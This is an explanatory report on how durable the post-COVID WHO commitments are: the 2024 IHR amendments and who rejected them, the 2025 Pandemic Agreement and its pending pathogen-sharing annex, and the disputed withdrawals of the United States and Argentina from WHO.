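# The durability of international pandemic commitments when states withdraw

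## What did states agree after COVID-19, and what would it mean for those agreements to last?

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, is the United Nations health agency, through which governments make common rules on infectious disease. After COVID-19, its member states produced two sets of new rules. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) of 2005, the binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to the international spread of disease. In May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a new treaty on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. Meanwhile the United States, and then Argentina, announced that they were leaving WHO. Years can pass before a pandemic tests these commitments, and governments often change in that time. When a government changes its mind, how much of its commitment survives depends only partly on law.

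### The failures behind the new rules

One complaint about the COVID-19 response was that the warning came late. WHO's members had requested a review from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of former heads of government and health experts. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), called the reporting and emergency procedures of the IHR "much too slow" for a fast-moving respiratory virus. The deadlines were short on paper, giving a state 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to tell WHO if it might amount to an international emergency. Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual pneumonia cases in late December 2019, and WHO's Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It was harsher about the period after the declaration, when most governments waited to see what would happen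 and February 2020 became a "lost month".

The other complaint was about unequal access to vaccines. At the end of 2021, roughly 75% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, against less than 2% in many low-income countries, according to *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*. In that study's simulation, full sharing of doses would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by then, though the estimate depends on assumptions such as people not changing their behaviour. The gap lasted into 2023. *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity* puts coverage in July of that year at 75% in high-income countries and 27% in low-income ones.

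Both complaints concern the unfinished part of the Pandemic Agreement, the annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (the PABS annex). Early in 2020 scientists put the genome of the new virus on an open platform, and laboratories used it to develop tests at record speed. But sharing of that kind gave the countries that supply samples and sequences no claim on the products. The annex is supposed to give them a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments in return for quickly sharing pathogens and their genetic sequences.

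### Treaties, regulations and recommendations

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) allows the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, to issue three kinds of instrument. They differ mainly in what a state must do before the instrument binds it.

The Pandemic Agreement is a treaty under Article 19, which covers "conventions or agreements" on any matter within WHO's competence. The Assembly adopts these treaties by a two-thirds vote, but members must opt in: a treaty comes into force for a member only when that member accepts it through its own constitutional process. Article 20 adds mild pressure by requiring each member to take action on acceptance within eighteen months of adoption. A member can refuse, but if it has not accepted by then, it must give the Director-General its reasons.

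Regulations under Articles 21 and 22 are instead opt-out. Once the Assembly has adopted a regulation and given notice of it, the regulation binds every member except those that reject it, or enter reservations to it, before a deadline. The Assembly can adopt regulations only in a few technical fields, such as quarantine, the naming of diseases, and standards for diagnostic tests and medicines. The IHR are the main example. Their 2024 amendments followed the same process and came into force for most members on 19 September 2025, though the United States and some others rejected them (Munoz Tellez, 2025, *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*).

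In practice, the two differ in what happens when a country does nothing. If its parliament is deadlocked or occupied with other matters, a treaty never binds the country, but a regulation does. Opt-out rules therefore gain members quickly, probably including some whose legislatures never discussed them. It isn't clear that these members are as committed to the rules as countries that had to overcome opposition to ratify them.

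Finally, Article 23 lets the Assembly make non-binding recommendations on any health matter. Although the IHR themselves are binding law, the advice that the Director-General issues under them during an emergency does not bind states either, as Munoz Tellez points out.

The Assembly again relied on recommendation in 2025. It urged states to further the Pandemic Agreement's aims before the Agreement takes effect, in the adopting resolution that WHO (2025) published with the treaty. If a pandemic emergency comes first, states are to follow the relevant provisions "on a voluntary basis". Until the Agreement takes effect, it can guide governments only as a recommendation does, although negotiators designed it as a treaty.

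### From a vote to a binding obligation

News reports often say that countries have "agreed" or "signed up to" a treaty, which can mean several different things. Suppose Ruritania, a fictional WHO member with an elected parliament, has helped negotiate a pandemic treaty.

The first formal step is adoption, which settles the text but places no new obligations on any state, whether it voted for or against. When the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, it explicitly recognized that each state remained free to consider the agreement under its own constitution.

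Next the treaty opens for signature, and Ruritania's health minister signs. This kind of signature declares an intention to join. The treaty's duties do not yet apply to Ruritania, but under the general law of treaties it should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, at least until it makes clear that it will not join.

A state ratifies a treaty to express its consent to be bound by it. In Ruritania, the parliament votes, and the government then deposits a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Acceptance, approval and accession (the usual term when a state joins without having signed) have the same legal effect. A treaty can stall at this stage for years, because the government that signed it may have lost its majority or left office.

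Even after a state ratifies a treaty, its obligations may not begin immediately. They begin when the treaty enters into force, which for most treaties with many members requires a set number of ratifications. A state that ratifies early has to wait for the others, and it is not a "Party" as the Pandemic Agreement defines that word until the treaty is in force for it. Representatives of 61 states signed WHO's Constitution on 22 July 1946, but it did not enter into force until 7 April 1948. An amendment to Article 7 that the World Health Assembly adopted in 1965 is still listed in the Constitution as not in force.

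Ruritania may support most of the treaty but object to one article, such as the one on sharing vaccine technology. It can then ratify with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes that article's effect for Ruritania alone. Some treaties restrict or forbid reservations.

Five years later, a new government in Ruritania wants to leave the treaty. It sends written notice under the withdrawal clause, which sets out when and how a party may leave. If the notice period is one year, Ruritania remains bound by all its obligations until that year ends. Withdrawal differs from rejecting a WHO regulation, which a state must do before a deadline and which prevents the obligation from arising. If Ruritania had rejected an amendment to the IHR in time, it would still be bound by the earlier text. Ruritania could also leave the treaty without leaving the organization that produced it, or the reverse,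 unless the rules of either one link the two.

### The negotiations from 2021 to November 2026

The Pandemic Agreement has completed only the first of these steps. The Independent Panel had wanted a framework convention within six months of its 2021 report. The actual dates were these:

- **1 December 2021.** A special session of the Assembly creates a negotiating body. In the World Health Assembly's *The World Together* (2021), the decision that started the talks, members leave the legal form open and ask for a result by the Assembly of May 2024.
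- **1 June 2024.** The Assembly adopts the IHR amendments by consensus. The treaty is not ready, and talks on it go on for another year.
- **20 May 2025.** The Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement without the PABS annex. States cannot sign until the Assembly has adopted the annex as well, and a new working group gets a year to write it.
- **19 September 2025.** The IHR amendments enter into force for most states.
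- **1 May 2026.** The working group asks for more time. WHO (2026) confirms in its announcement that states need the finished annex before they can proceed to signature and ratification.
- **May 2026.** The Assembly moves the deadline to its session of May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if negotiators finish early, as WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) records.
- **July 2026.** The African countries and the European Union put forward rival designs for the annex. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes them as differing on where pathogen samples and data should be held and on when the duty to share benefits should begin.
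- **13 November 2026.** The ninth round of talks ends without agreement. The co-chair speaks of considerable progress, and News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March.

Governments disagree over how binding the annex should be, but a general lack of support does not seem to be holding up the Agreement. A few weeks before the ninth round, heads of state and government at the United Nations General Assembly welcomed it and called for the annex to be finished, according to remarks by WHO's Director-General reported by Cullinan (2026) in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. In *WHA79*, Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) attribute much of the delay to rich countries' reluctance to accept a legally binding contract at the point when someone obtains a pathogen or its sequence.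 They write for the Third World Network, which takes the developing countries' side in this dispute, but the statements they collected from the floor in May 2026 do show one government after another asking for the legal certainty of such a contract.

Article 20 gives members eighteen months to act on a new treaty. Counted from 20 May 2025, that period ended on 20 November 2026, when no state had yet been able to sign.

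### Four ways in which a commitment can last

When people ask whether an agreement is durable, they may have any of four things in mind. Ruritania can serve for these as well.

In the narrowest, legal sense, an agreement lasts for Ruritania as long as Ruritania still has obligations under the treaty. A lawyer can usually determine whether it does, and the day those obligations end, from the withdrawal clause and the record of notices.

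Compliance means that a state does what a treaty requires. A state can remain bound for decades and fall short the whole time, even without ill will. Munoz Tellez describes persistent gaps in compliance with the International Health Regulations (IHR) and attributes them partly to the systemic obstacles developing countries face in building the public health capacities the rules require. Even full compliance achieves little when the rules require little. During the lost month of February 2020, the IHR were in force almost everywhere and obliged states to detect and report outbreaks. But WHO's advice on how to respond to the virus was not binding, so a government that waited may have broken no rule.

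Durability also depends on membership, meaning whether the other states stay after Ruritania leaves. Its neighbours might leave too, unite in support of the agreements, or stay but ask for easier terms. Argentina announced its departure from WHO after the United States did. That kind of sequence worries people, though the order of the two announcements can't establish that one caused the other.

The last is the practical work, in which laboratories exchange samples, officials answer each other's outbreak alerts and factories deliver vaccines. This work can continue after the legal bond ends. Ruritania's national laboratory, for example, may keep sending virus samples abroad after the withdrawal takes effect because its own scientists want the results. The work can also collapse while every legal bond is intact, for instance if Ruritania remains a member but stops paying its dues.

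Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A list of parties to a treaty shows the legal bond and membership, but almost nothing about whether states report outbreaks on time. A laboratory network that keeps running after a withdrawal is good for public health, but the government that left can shut down its part at any time without breaking the treaty. The practical work matters most to people threatened by an outbreak, and it is the hardest of the four to measure.

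Two of the four cannot be tested yet for the Pandemic Agreement. No state is bound by it, so none can withdraw from it or violate it. Researchers can still observe whether governments keep negotiating and whether they voluntarily do any of what the text would require once in force.

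## Can a state leave the World Health Organization?

The United States and Argentina have already tried to withdraw from WHO, the organization that produced the Pandemic Agreement. The US government says it left on 22 January 2026, and Argentina's government says it left on 17 March. WHO's other members have not formally recognized either departure. Both governments act as non-members regardless of their legal status, but that status affects how much money they owe and how easily a later government could return.

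### Why the Constitution has no exit clause

The drafters of the 1946 WHO Constitution deliberately left out a withdrawal clause. They thought an organization fighting diseases that cross borders had to include every country, and their model, the United Nations Charter, had no such clause either. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) quotes a January 2026 report to member states in which WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, recounted this history.

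The drafters made one statement about leaving, in the record of their negotiations, which would let a member withdraw if it could not accept a later amendment to the Constitution. An amendment binds all members once the Assembly has adopted it and two-thirds of them have accepted it, so a state could be bound by a change it had voted against. Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026) treats the statement as evidence against any wider right to leave, since drafters who considered exit and allowed it in one case presumably meant to exclude it in others. That seems a fair reading of their intentions. The statement does not help Argentina or the United States, because neither bases its departure on an amendment to the Constitution.

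### The Soviet bloc's departure and return

Members first announced that they were leaving WHO within a year of its founding. The Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Bulgaria, Romania, Albania and Czechoslovakia sent notice in 1949 and 1950. They were dissatisfied with the agency's work and with American influence over it, according to Devex's *How could the US withdraw from WHO?* Most declared that they no longer considered themselves members, and only a few claimed a legal right to withdraw.

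Brock Chisholm, the first Director-General, replied that the Constitution had no provision for withdrawal and that he therefore "cannot accept your communication as withdrawal from the Organization". He suggested listing these countries as non-active members. In May 1950 the Assembly resolved that WHO would always welcome their return to full cooperation. It gave a similar answer to the Republic of China, which had also sent notice of withdrawal. *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2020), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes both episodes.

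The Republic of China came back in 1953 and the Soviet Union in 1955, followed by other members of the Soviet bloc. None of them had to join again. The Assembly asked the returning Soviet-bloc states to pay a token fraction of what they would have owed as active members during their absence. The UN's treaty records still date Russia's membership from 24 March 1948, before the Soviet Union withdrew.

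WHO's refusal to recognize the departures made returning easy, but it's hard to argue that it made anyone return sooner. The Soviet Union stayed away for six years and came back two years after Stalin's death, so the timing probably had more to do with politics in Moscow than with the Assembly's resolutions. The arrangement was also financially awkward, because a government that left and later returned paid less than one that stayed and paid its dues throughout.

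### The right that the United States reserved

The United States is in a different legal position from every other member because it set terms for leaving before it joined. Members of Congress had noticed that the WHO Constitution had no withdrawal clause. In the joint resolution of 14 June 1948 that authorized membership, Congress reserved the right to withdraw "on a one-year notice", provided that US financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". President Truman accepted the Constitution subject to that resolution and enclosed a copy. On 2 July the first World Health Assembly unanimously recognized the ratification as valid. The British representative told the delegates there was no point in denying that conditions were attached.

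International law on such reservations was unsettled in 1948. Still, the unanimous vote is a strong reason to treat the American right to withdraw as valid, as the journal note argues, and WHO does not contest it. The dispute today is over whether the United States has met its own conditions for leaving.

President Donald Trump first gave notice on 6 July 2020, after accusing WHO of bias towards China and of mishandling COVID-19. The exit would have taken effect a year later, but Joe Biden reversed the decision on 20 January 2021, the day he took office.

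Trump started earlier in his second term, signing the order to leave on his first day back, 20 January 2025. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the Constitution's treaty records, received notice two days later. The UN's official notification to other governments, *United States of America* (2025), gave 22 January 2026 as the date on which withdrawal "would take effect" under the 1948 resolution. The one-year notice period had saved American membership in 2020 only because a presidential election fell within it, and this time none did.

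On the day its withdrawal was due to take effect, the US government announced that it had left WHO. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Fact Sheet* describes the legal process as complete. By then the government had ended its funding for WHO, recalled its staff and stopped taking part in WHO's governing bodies and technical groups. It had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025.

### Is payment a condition of leaving?

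The Director-General submitted report EB158/45 to WHO's Executive Board, the 34-member body that prepares the Assembly's work. In it, he rejected any general right to withdraw, citing the drafting history, the Soviet-bloc precedent and the general law of treaties. He was more cautious about the United States. According to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, he left member states to decide which year is the "current fiscal year" and whether the right to withdraw depends on payment at all.

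The "current fiscal year" could mean 2025, when the United States gave notice, or 2026, when its exit was due to take effect. WHO has noted that the phrase might cover part or all of 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*. It is also unclear whether meeting obligations "in full" for a year means paying only that year's dues or clearing older arrears too.

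The surviving record from Congress offers limited help in deciding whether the United States must pay through the year it gave notice or the year it left. At a hearing in July 1947, the chair of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations said that withdrawal would include "an obligation to pay our assessments for whatever current year in which we withdraw". The stated purpose was to avoid abruptly upsetting WHO's finances. Taken alone, those words fit the year of departure better than the year of notice. But the first Senate draft had a notice period of only 90 days, so both would usually have fallen in the same year, and the senators had little reason to choose between them. The legal analysis in Just Security concludes that the United States owes at least everything due through 2025. The United States has paid for neither year, so the choice affects only how much it owes.

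It matters much more whether full payment is a condition precedent, meaning something that must happen before a right takes effect. If it is, the withdrawal notice has not taken effect, the United States is still a member, and the amount it owes grows every year. If payment is only a duty that comes with leaving, the United States left in January 2026 and still owes the money.

*US withdraws from the World Health Organisation* (Rigby and Farge, 2026) reports that a State Department official disputed that the 1948 statute makes payment a condition of withdrawal. According to The Express Tribune, a spokesperson added that WHO's failures during the pandemic had cost the country trillions of dollars, a loss "beyond a down payment" on anything it might owe. That argument concerns fairness and has no bearing on what Congress meant in 1948. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a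 conservative think tank, defends the exit on grounds of sovereignty. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026), he compared WHO to a boyfriend who tells his girlfriend she can't break up with him because she still has his promise ring.

WHO has the stronger argument because Congress attached the payment clause directly to the right to withdraw, with the words "provided, however". In July 2020 the UN Secretary-General's spokesperson also described full payment as one of the conditions of withdrawal and said the UN was checking whether the United States had met them all. Just Security adds that the clause would lose its purpose if a government could leave first and decide later whether to pay.

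This last point is not quite conclusive. The clause could have been meant only to promise a full year's dues even if the United States left partway through the year, and a lawyer for the US government could cite the senator's mention of "an obligation" in 1947 as support. But the government has published little legal argument, and it has not offered to pay the debt after leaving, even though it would owe the money on its own reading.

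### Why estimates of the debt range from $133 million to $280 million

News reports give several figures for the unpaid dues, and most of the difference seems to come from currency. WHO assessed the United States at $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025, for the total of $260.6 million in Fletcher's report. *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) gives the lower figure of about $133 million, which Just Security breaks down into $65 million for each of the two years and a little over $3 million left from 2023.

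The $65 million is half of $130.3 million, probably because of a WHO accounting rule. Since 2014, under the procedure in WHO's *Assessed Contributions*, the organization has invoiced any member that owes $200,000 or more a year half in US dollars and half in Swiss francs. If so, the $133 million is only the dollar half of the debt.

The 2026 dues fit this explanation. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that WHO expected about $692.9 million in dues for that year with the United States and $537.4 million without it, a difference of roughly $155 million. Just Security puts the American dues for 2026 at just over $77 million, about half that difference.

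WHO officials put the American dues for 2024 and 2025 at $278 million in January 2026, and reports in May put them at about $280 million. The exchange rate may account for most of the increase over $260.6 million, since WHO bills half the dues in francs and a stronger franc would raise their dollar value, but that is a guess. None of these sums includes voluntary funding. Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* lists $490.3 million of American commitments for 2024–25 separate from the dues.

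Part of the US debt to WHO predates Trump's second administration. The 2024 dues were already late when Biden left office, as American dues to UN agencies often are. The United States was also behind in July 2020, when it owed WHO about $99 million, including $41 million from earlier years.

### Argentina's appeal to general treaty law

Argentina has no reserved right to withdraw from WHO. In a letter dated 25 February 2025, its foreign minister told the UN Secretary-General that Argentina was leaving under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties. The withdrawal would take effect one year after the Secretary-General received the letter, which arrived on 17 March.

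Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, identifies Articles 54 and 56 as the basis of the Argentine case. Article 54 allows a party to leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. The WHO Constitution has no exit clause, and not all the other parties have consented, so only Article 56 could permit withdrawal. Article 56, which covers treaties without an exit clause, presumes that a party may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that qualifies must give at least twelve months' notice.

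Argentina met the notice requirement, but giving notice doesn't create a right to withdraw. The drafting history is evidence that WHO's founders did not intend to allow withdrawal, except over an unacceptable amendment. It is easier to argue that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and several governments have made a version of this argument, saying that sovereign states are free to choose which organizations they belong to. The law was also less settled in the 1940s than the Convention's later text might suggest. Argentina's case is therefore weak but not absurd, and WHO's members have never asked a court to decide the question.

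The UN's Legal Counsel told WHO that the Secretary-General could not determine whether to accept Argentina's notice of withdrawal, because WHO's Constitution had no exit provision and no identical case had arisen. The Secretary-General would be guided by the World Health Assembly. WHO's *Collaboration within the United Nations system and with other intergovernmental organizations* (2025) describes this exchange and includes Tedros's proposal to send the matter to the Executive Board for a year because members had too little time to prepare. Meanwhile, a coalition of Argentine organizations asked Tedros to reject the notice, arguing that Argentina's own constitution required its Congress to approve the exit (Ravelo, 2025, *NGOs ask Tedros to reject Argentina's move to withdraw from WHO*).

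In his January 2026 report, Tedros wrote that members should not accept Argentina's notice of withdrawal as effective unless the Assembly chose to depart from its past approach. Argentina and Israel then submitted a draft to the Board that recommended recognizing the exit.

Accounts of what the Board did on 6 February 2026 conflict. Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, says the Board adopted the draft without objection. Think Global Health says in one passage that the draft was adopted and in another that the Board failed to reach consensus. Fletcher (2026), in *Argentina*, gives the fullest account of the debate and largely reconciles the two. The Board agreed to send the draft to the Assembly, but some members reserved their final position, and Australia and Switzerland pointed to unresolved legal questions. Nobody blocked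 the text, but this didn't mean that the members had accepted Argentina's legal argument.

The Board took no position on the American withdrawal. Of its 34 members, only Israel spoke about it, saying that the withdrawal had already taken effect and that WHO had no reason to discuss it further. China, which was not on the Board, said it was astonished by the silence.

Argentina's foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, declared the exit complete on 17 March 2026. Two months later, Paraguay proposed that the Assembly recognize the withdrawal, while a group including Norway and Germany proposed leaving Argentina's status ambiguous. After a day of negotiation on 22 May, Norway and Paraguay agreed on a text that took note of the Argentine letter and resolved that "it is not considered that any further action at this stage is desirable". WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of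 global health architecture* confirms that delegates approved the text by consensus in Committee B, one of the Assembly's two main committees.

The compromise took its language from the 1950 resolution on the Soviet bloc, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026). Both texts promised that WHO would always welcome the absent state's full cooperation. Bolivia and Chile said they respected Argentina's sovereign decision, while Sigrid Kranawetter, WHO's director for governing bodies, called the word "withdrawal" legally incorrect. Neither side had to concede its position. In *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), former WHO Legal Counsel Gian Luca Burci says he expects the UN to keep listing Argentina and the United States as members.

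### Staying in the regional organization

Argentina wants to leave WHO but remain in the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is 46 years older than WHO and has its own budget and governing bodies. PAHO has also served as WHO's regional office for the Americas since 1949, so a country there can try to keep its regional ties while leaving the global organization. The United States has also stayed in PAHO, though by February 2026 it owed PAHO $136.5 million, including its 2026 dues.

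One attraction of the Pan American Health Organization for Argentina is its Revolving Fund, through which countries in the region buy vaccines together at lower prices. Argentina's ambassador in Geneva promised that his country would keep following the International Health Regulations.

According to Think Global Health, it is unclear whether this arrangement can last, since no country had tried it before. For example, nobody knows whether Argentina may vote in PAHO when PAHO acts as part of WHO. An early test came in 2026, when a cluster of hantavirus cases was reported on a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port. Think Global Health describes confusion over whether Argentina should notify PAHO or WHO, but Kranawetter said that WHO had been working "very closely" with Argentina on hantavirus. Both accounts could be true, and cooperation on one small outbreak is weak evidence of how the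 arrangement would work in a pandemic.

If regional membership turns out to be enough, other governments short of money may be tempted to follow Argentina out of the WHO. Think Global Health considers this a bigger danger than the loss of Argentina itself, whose dues were only about $4.1 million a year.

### The decision to suspend the American vote

The Assembly dealt with the United States less directly. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reports that on 21 May 2026, Committee B approved a resolution to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues for 2024 and 2025 are still unpaid. Article 7 of the WHO Constitution allows this penalty, which WHO normally applies once a member owes two full years of dues. The same resolution listed nine developing countries, including Nigeria and Panama.

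The decision to suspend the United States' vote treats it as a member, since only members have votes. Burci called the decision "consequential" for this reason, though he acknowledged the ambiguities. It is less clear how deliberate the members were. They approved the American suspension without debate, in a routine text about late payers, and some may have preferred that to taking a position openly. Still, the decision is consistent with the Director-General's report and the treatment of Argentina a day later.

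Committee texts go to a closing plenary session, which usually approves them in quick succession. That session was due on Saturday 23 May. Health Policy Watch published its report before the session, as did Sassmannshausen, who wrote that the Assembly had moved to suspend the American vote. Plenary approval is likely, but these reports establish only what the committee decided.

The penalty looks like a weak way to get the money. Before the committee met, Iran paid enough to keep its vote, presumably because it wanted to use it. But the US government has already stopped taking part in the meetings where it could vote.

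### Who could enforce the 1948 condition in the United States?

WHO cannot collect the debt, so any enforcement would fall to American institutions. The 1948 condition is part of an act of Congress, so it may limit the president under domestic as well as international law. The journal note on the 2020 withdrawal argues that a president who withdrew the country without meeting the condition would violate a congressional mandate. American courts regard presidential power as being at its "lowest ebb" when a president acts against the will of Congress.

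Whether a president needs Congress's approval to leave is less settled. Presidents have occasionally withdrawn on their own from organizations the country had joined by joint resolution, and no court has ruled on the practice. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University who directs a WHO collaborating centre, calls the departure without payment a clear violation of US law. But he expects Trump to get away with it, since as of January 2026 nobody had sued and Congress showed no sign of intervening.

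In practice, only Congress could enforce the condition, according to the January 2026 update to *Q&A on Trump's Impending Exit from the World Health Organization* (2025). Terrell (2026), in *Congress Wants to Make America's WHO Exit Permanent*, instead urges Congress to prevent a future administration from reinstating membership. The article, published in the partisan magazine The New American, is better evidence of what opponents of WHO want than of what Congress will do. It does show that they regard the present exit as reversible.

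### How a later president could return

If WHO is right that the exit never took effect, the United States would not need to rejoin under a new president. The government could tell the UN that it was dropping the 2025 notice and start sending delegates again. Congress would have to fund the arrears, but probably not all at once. WHO lets members in debt negotiate a repayment plan that restores their vote, and the Soviet-bloc precedent suggests that it would charge less for years of inactivity. Tedros has already said that "money can be adjusted".

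A return would be harder if the Assembly had by then recognized the withdrawal, because the United States would have to accept the WHO Constitution again. Any UN member may join that way, but American lawyers would have to determine whether the 1948 authorization still applied or Congress had to pass a new one. The Assembly has spared a future president that problem by not deciding whether to recognize the withdrawal. It has also left the original American right to withdraw in place, so that president's successor could withdraw again on a year's notice.

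Although only the United States had a recognized right to leave, both it and Argentina declared themselves out a year after giving notice. In a 2025 budget paper, WHO planned its 2026–27 finances on the assumption that the United States would pay nothing, whatever it might legally owe, and then made deep cuts. The lack of a withdrawal clause in WHO's constitution has kept a way back open for both countries, on terms that history suggests would be generous. But it did not keep either government participating, and if an American president rejoined after May 2027, the other members might already have finished the annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines without the United States.

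## Who is bound by the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations?

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) have bound about 180 states since 19 September 2025, because those states did not reject them before the deadline. A state can reject a new WHO rule without leaving the organization. The United States and Argentina did both, and each sent its rejection letter in July 2025, when it was indisputably still a member. Nine other governments also rejected the amendments before the deadline, most of them because they had not finished their domestic procedures.

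### What the amendments changed

The amendments began largely as an American project. In January 2022 the United States, which then opposed a separate pandemic treaty, sent WHO a broad package of proposed changes to the IHR. That same month WHO's Executive Board urged members to consider amendments. World leaders were also calling for a treaty, and the two negotiations ran side by side (Berman, 2024, *The New IHR Amendments 2024*). Members submitted more than 300 proposals, but the Assembly adopted a much smaller set on the last day of its 2024 session.

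The best-known addition in the 2024 amendments is a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Previously the Director-General could declare only a public health emergency of international concern, as he did for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. A pandemic emergency is such an emergency caused by a communicable disease. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require coordinated international action. A high risk of the spread, overload and disruption is enough, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before they occur.

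For governments, the higher level changes little by itself. The IHR articles on WHO's advice, assistance and access to medical products apply to both kinds of emergency. The new level would matter more under the Pandemic Agreement, which uses the same definition and attaches its own legal effects to it. Until the agreement takes effect, the new level is mainly a stronger warning, and it isn't obvious that one would have persuaded the governments that waited through February 2020 to act sooner.

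Each state must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the regulations are carried out across its government. The 2005 text required only a "focal point", an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The new duty is binding but not burdensome, because one body can fill both roles. China, for example, gave both to its disease control administration.

The most demanding firm duty requires every state to build and maintain "core capacities", the basic abilities to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. The amendments added several, including access to health services and products, and "addressing misinformation and disinformation" as part of communicating risk. States have five years to build their capacities, with possible extensions. But read literally, the five years start when the Regulations first bound a state, which for most was in 2007, so the new capacities have no clear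 deadline.

The duties on money and medical products carry far more qualifications. States must "maintain or increase domestic funding, as necessary", subject to their own law and available resources, so a government that cut its budget could probably still argue that it had complied. The same qualification covers the duty to help other states during an emergency. Developing countries had asked for a new fund but got a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which is to study needs, identify existing sources of money and encourage voluntary contributions.

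WHO took on firmer obligations than its members did. During an emergency, the Director-General must assess which products countries need and work to remove barriers to access. If the manufacturer consents, WHO must also send a product's technical file to any state within 30 days of its request, which can speed up national approval. Critics have objected that WHO was already doing much of this.

A committee of all the parties is to oversee implementation, with its first meeting due by September 2026. The United States and the European Union had wanted something closer to a compliance body, but members agreed on a committee that is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and cannot punish anyone. After a change of administration, the United States rejected the final text as an overreach.

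### Two timetables for refusing

In the resolution adopting the amendments, the World Health Assembly expressly recognized each state's right to reject them or enter reservations. The period for doing so differed in length among states and began when the Director-General formally notified members, more than three months after the vote.

| Step | Most parties | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia |
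|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts the amendments | 1 June 2024 | 1 June 2024 |
| Director-General notifies members | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2024 |
| Last day to reject or reserve | 19 July 2025 (10 months) | 19 March 2026 (18 months) |
| Entry into force without a rejection | 19 September 2025 (12 months) | 19 September 2026 (24 months) |

The 2024 amendments have different deadlines for different states because of an earlier amendment. Previously, parties had 18 months to reject an amendment, which took effect after 24 months. In 2022 the World Health Assembly shortened these periods to 10 and 12 months. The shorter periods came into force on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the 2024 amendments, but the old periods still applied to the four states that had rejected the change.

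Their reasons varied. Slovakia's health minister objected that some proposals then under negotiation would conflict with the constitution and needed longer scrutiny. New Zealand's new government wanted time to think. In June 2024 its Ministry of Health said the country would have 18 months to decide on the new package, and another six months before it took effect.

Ten months is short for a government that needs a vote in parliament. The faster timetable probably led to some rejections that the old one would have avoided, but it can't explain all of them. The Netherlands had the full 18 months and still rejected the amendments in February 2025, over a year before its deadline, because it already expected its parliamentary procedure to run past that date.

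### Eleven rejections, mostly provisional

WHO reported in a circular letter of 8 August 2025 that 11 of the 196 parties had rejected the amendments, two had made reservations and eight had made declarations asking for more time to adapt their laws.

Seven of the 11 said they were only waiting for domestic procedures: Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Austria called its rejection preliminary and promised to withdraw it once parliament approved the amendments. Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" having to refuse, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes the outcome of the talks as a historic success for global health policy. In its rejection letter, the Philippines welcomed the amendments and said it was already taking steps to implement them. The Czech government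 wrote that it "may" withdraw its rejection once its procedures were complete, whereas Germany wrote "will".

The other four made no such promise. Argentina cited a review of the "legal, institutional and budgetary implications". The United States and Italy gave no reasons in their letters. Israel referred to "current circumstances" and left open accepting the amendments later, so its position is harder to classify.

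Eight states (Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa) accepted the amendments but declared that they needed up to a further year, until 19 September 2026, to change their laws. Several described the same parliamentary delays as the states that rejected the amendments. Whether a state rejected them or made a declaration probably depended on whether its constitution lets the government accept an obligation first and legislate afterwards. Some of the eight states' letters list the laws that need changing, which suggests that at least some of the states that did not reject the amendments had read them.

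Only Switzerland and the Holy See made reservations. Switzerland made one, stating that it would apply the new capacity to address misinformation only with strict regard for freedom of expression. The Holy See, which is a party to the IHR but not a member of WHO, made two. It reserved the right to decide case by case whether to follow the new financial mechanism, and it refused to let the Assembly handle any dispute between it and WHO over the amendments.

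In November 2025, WHO's compilation of the parties' letters still included all 11 rejections. None of the seven waiting governments had given a date by which it expected to finish. The withdrawal of a rejection normally takes effect on the day the Director-General receives it, so the number of rejections may have fallen since.

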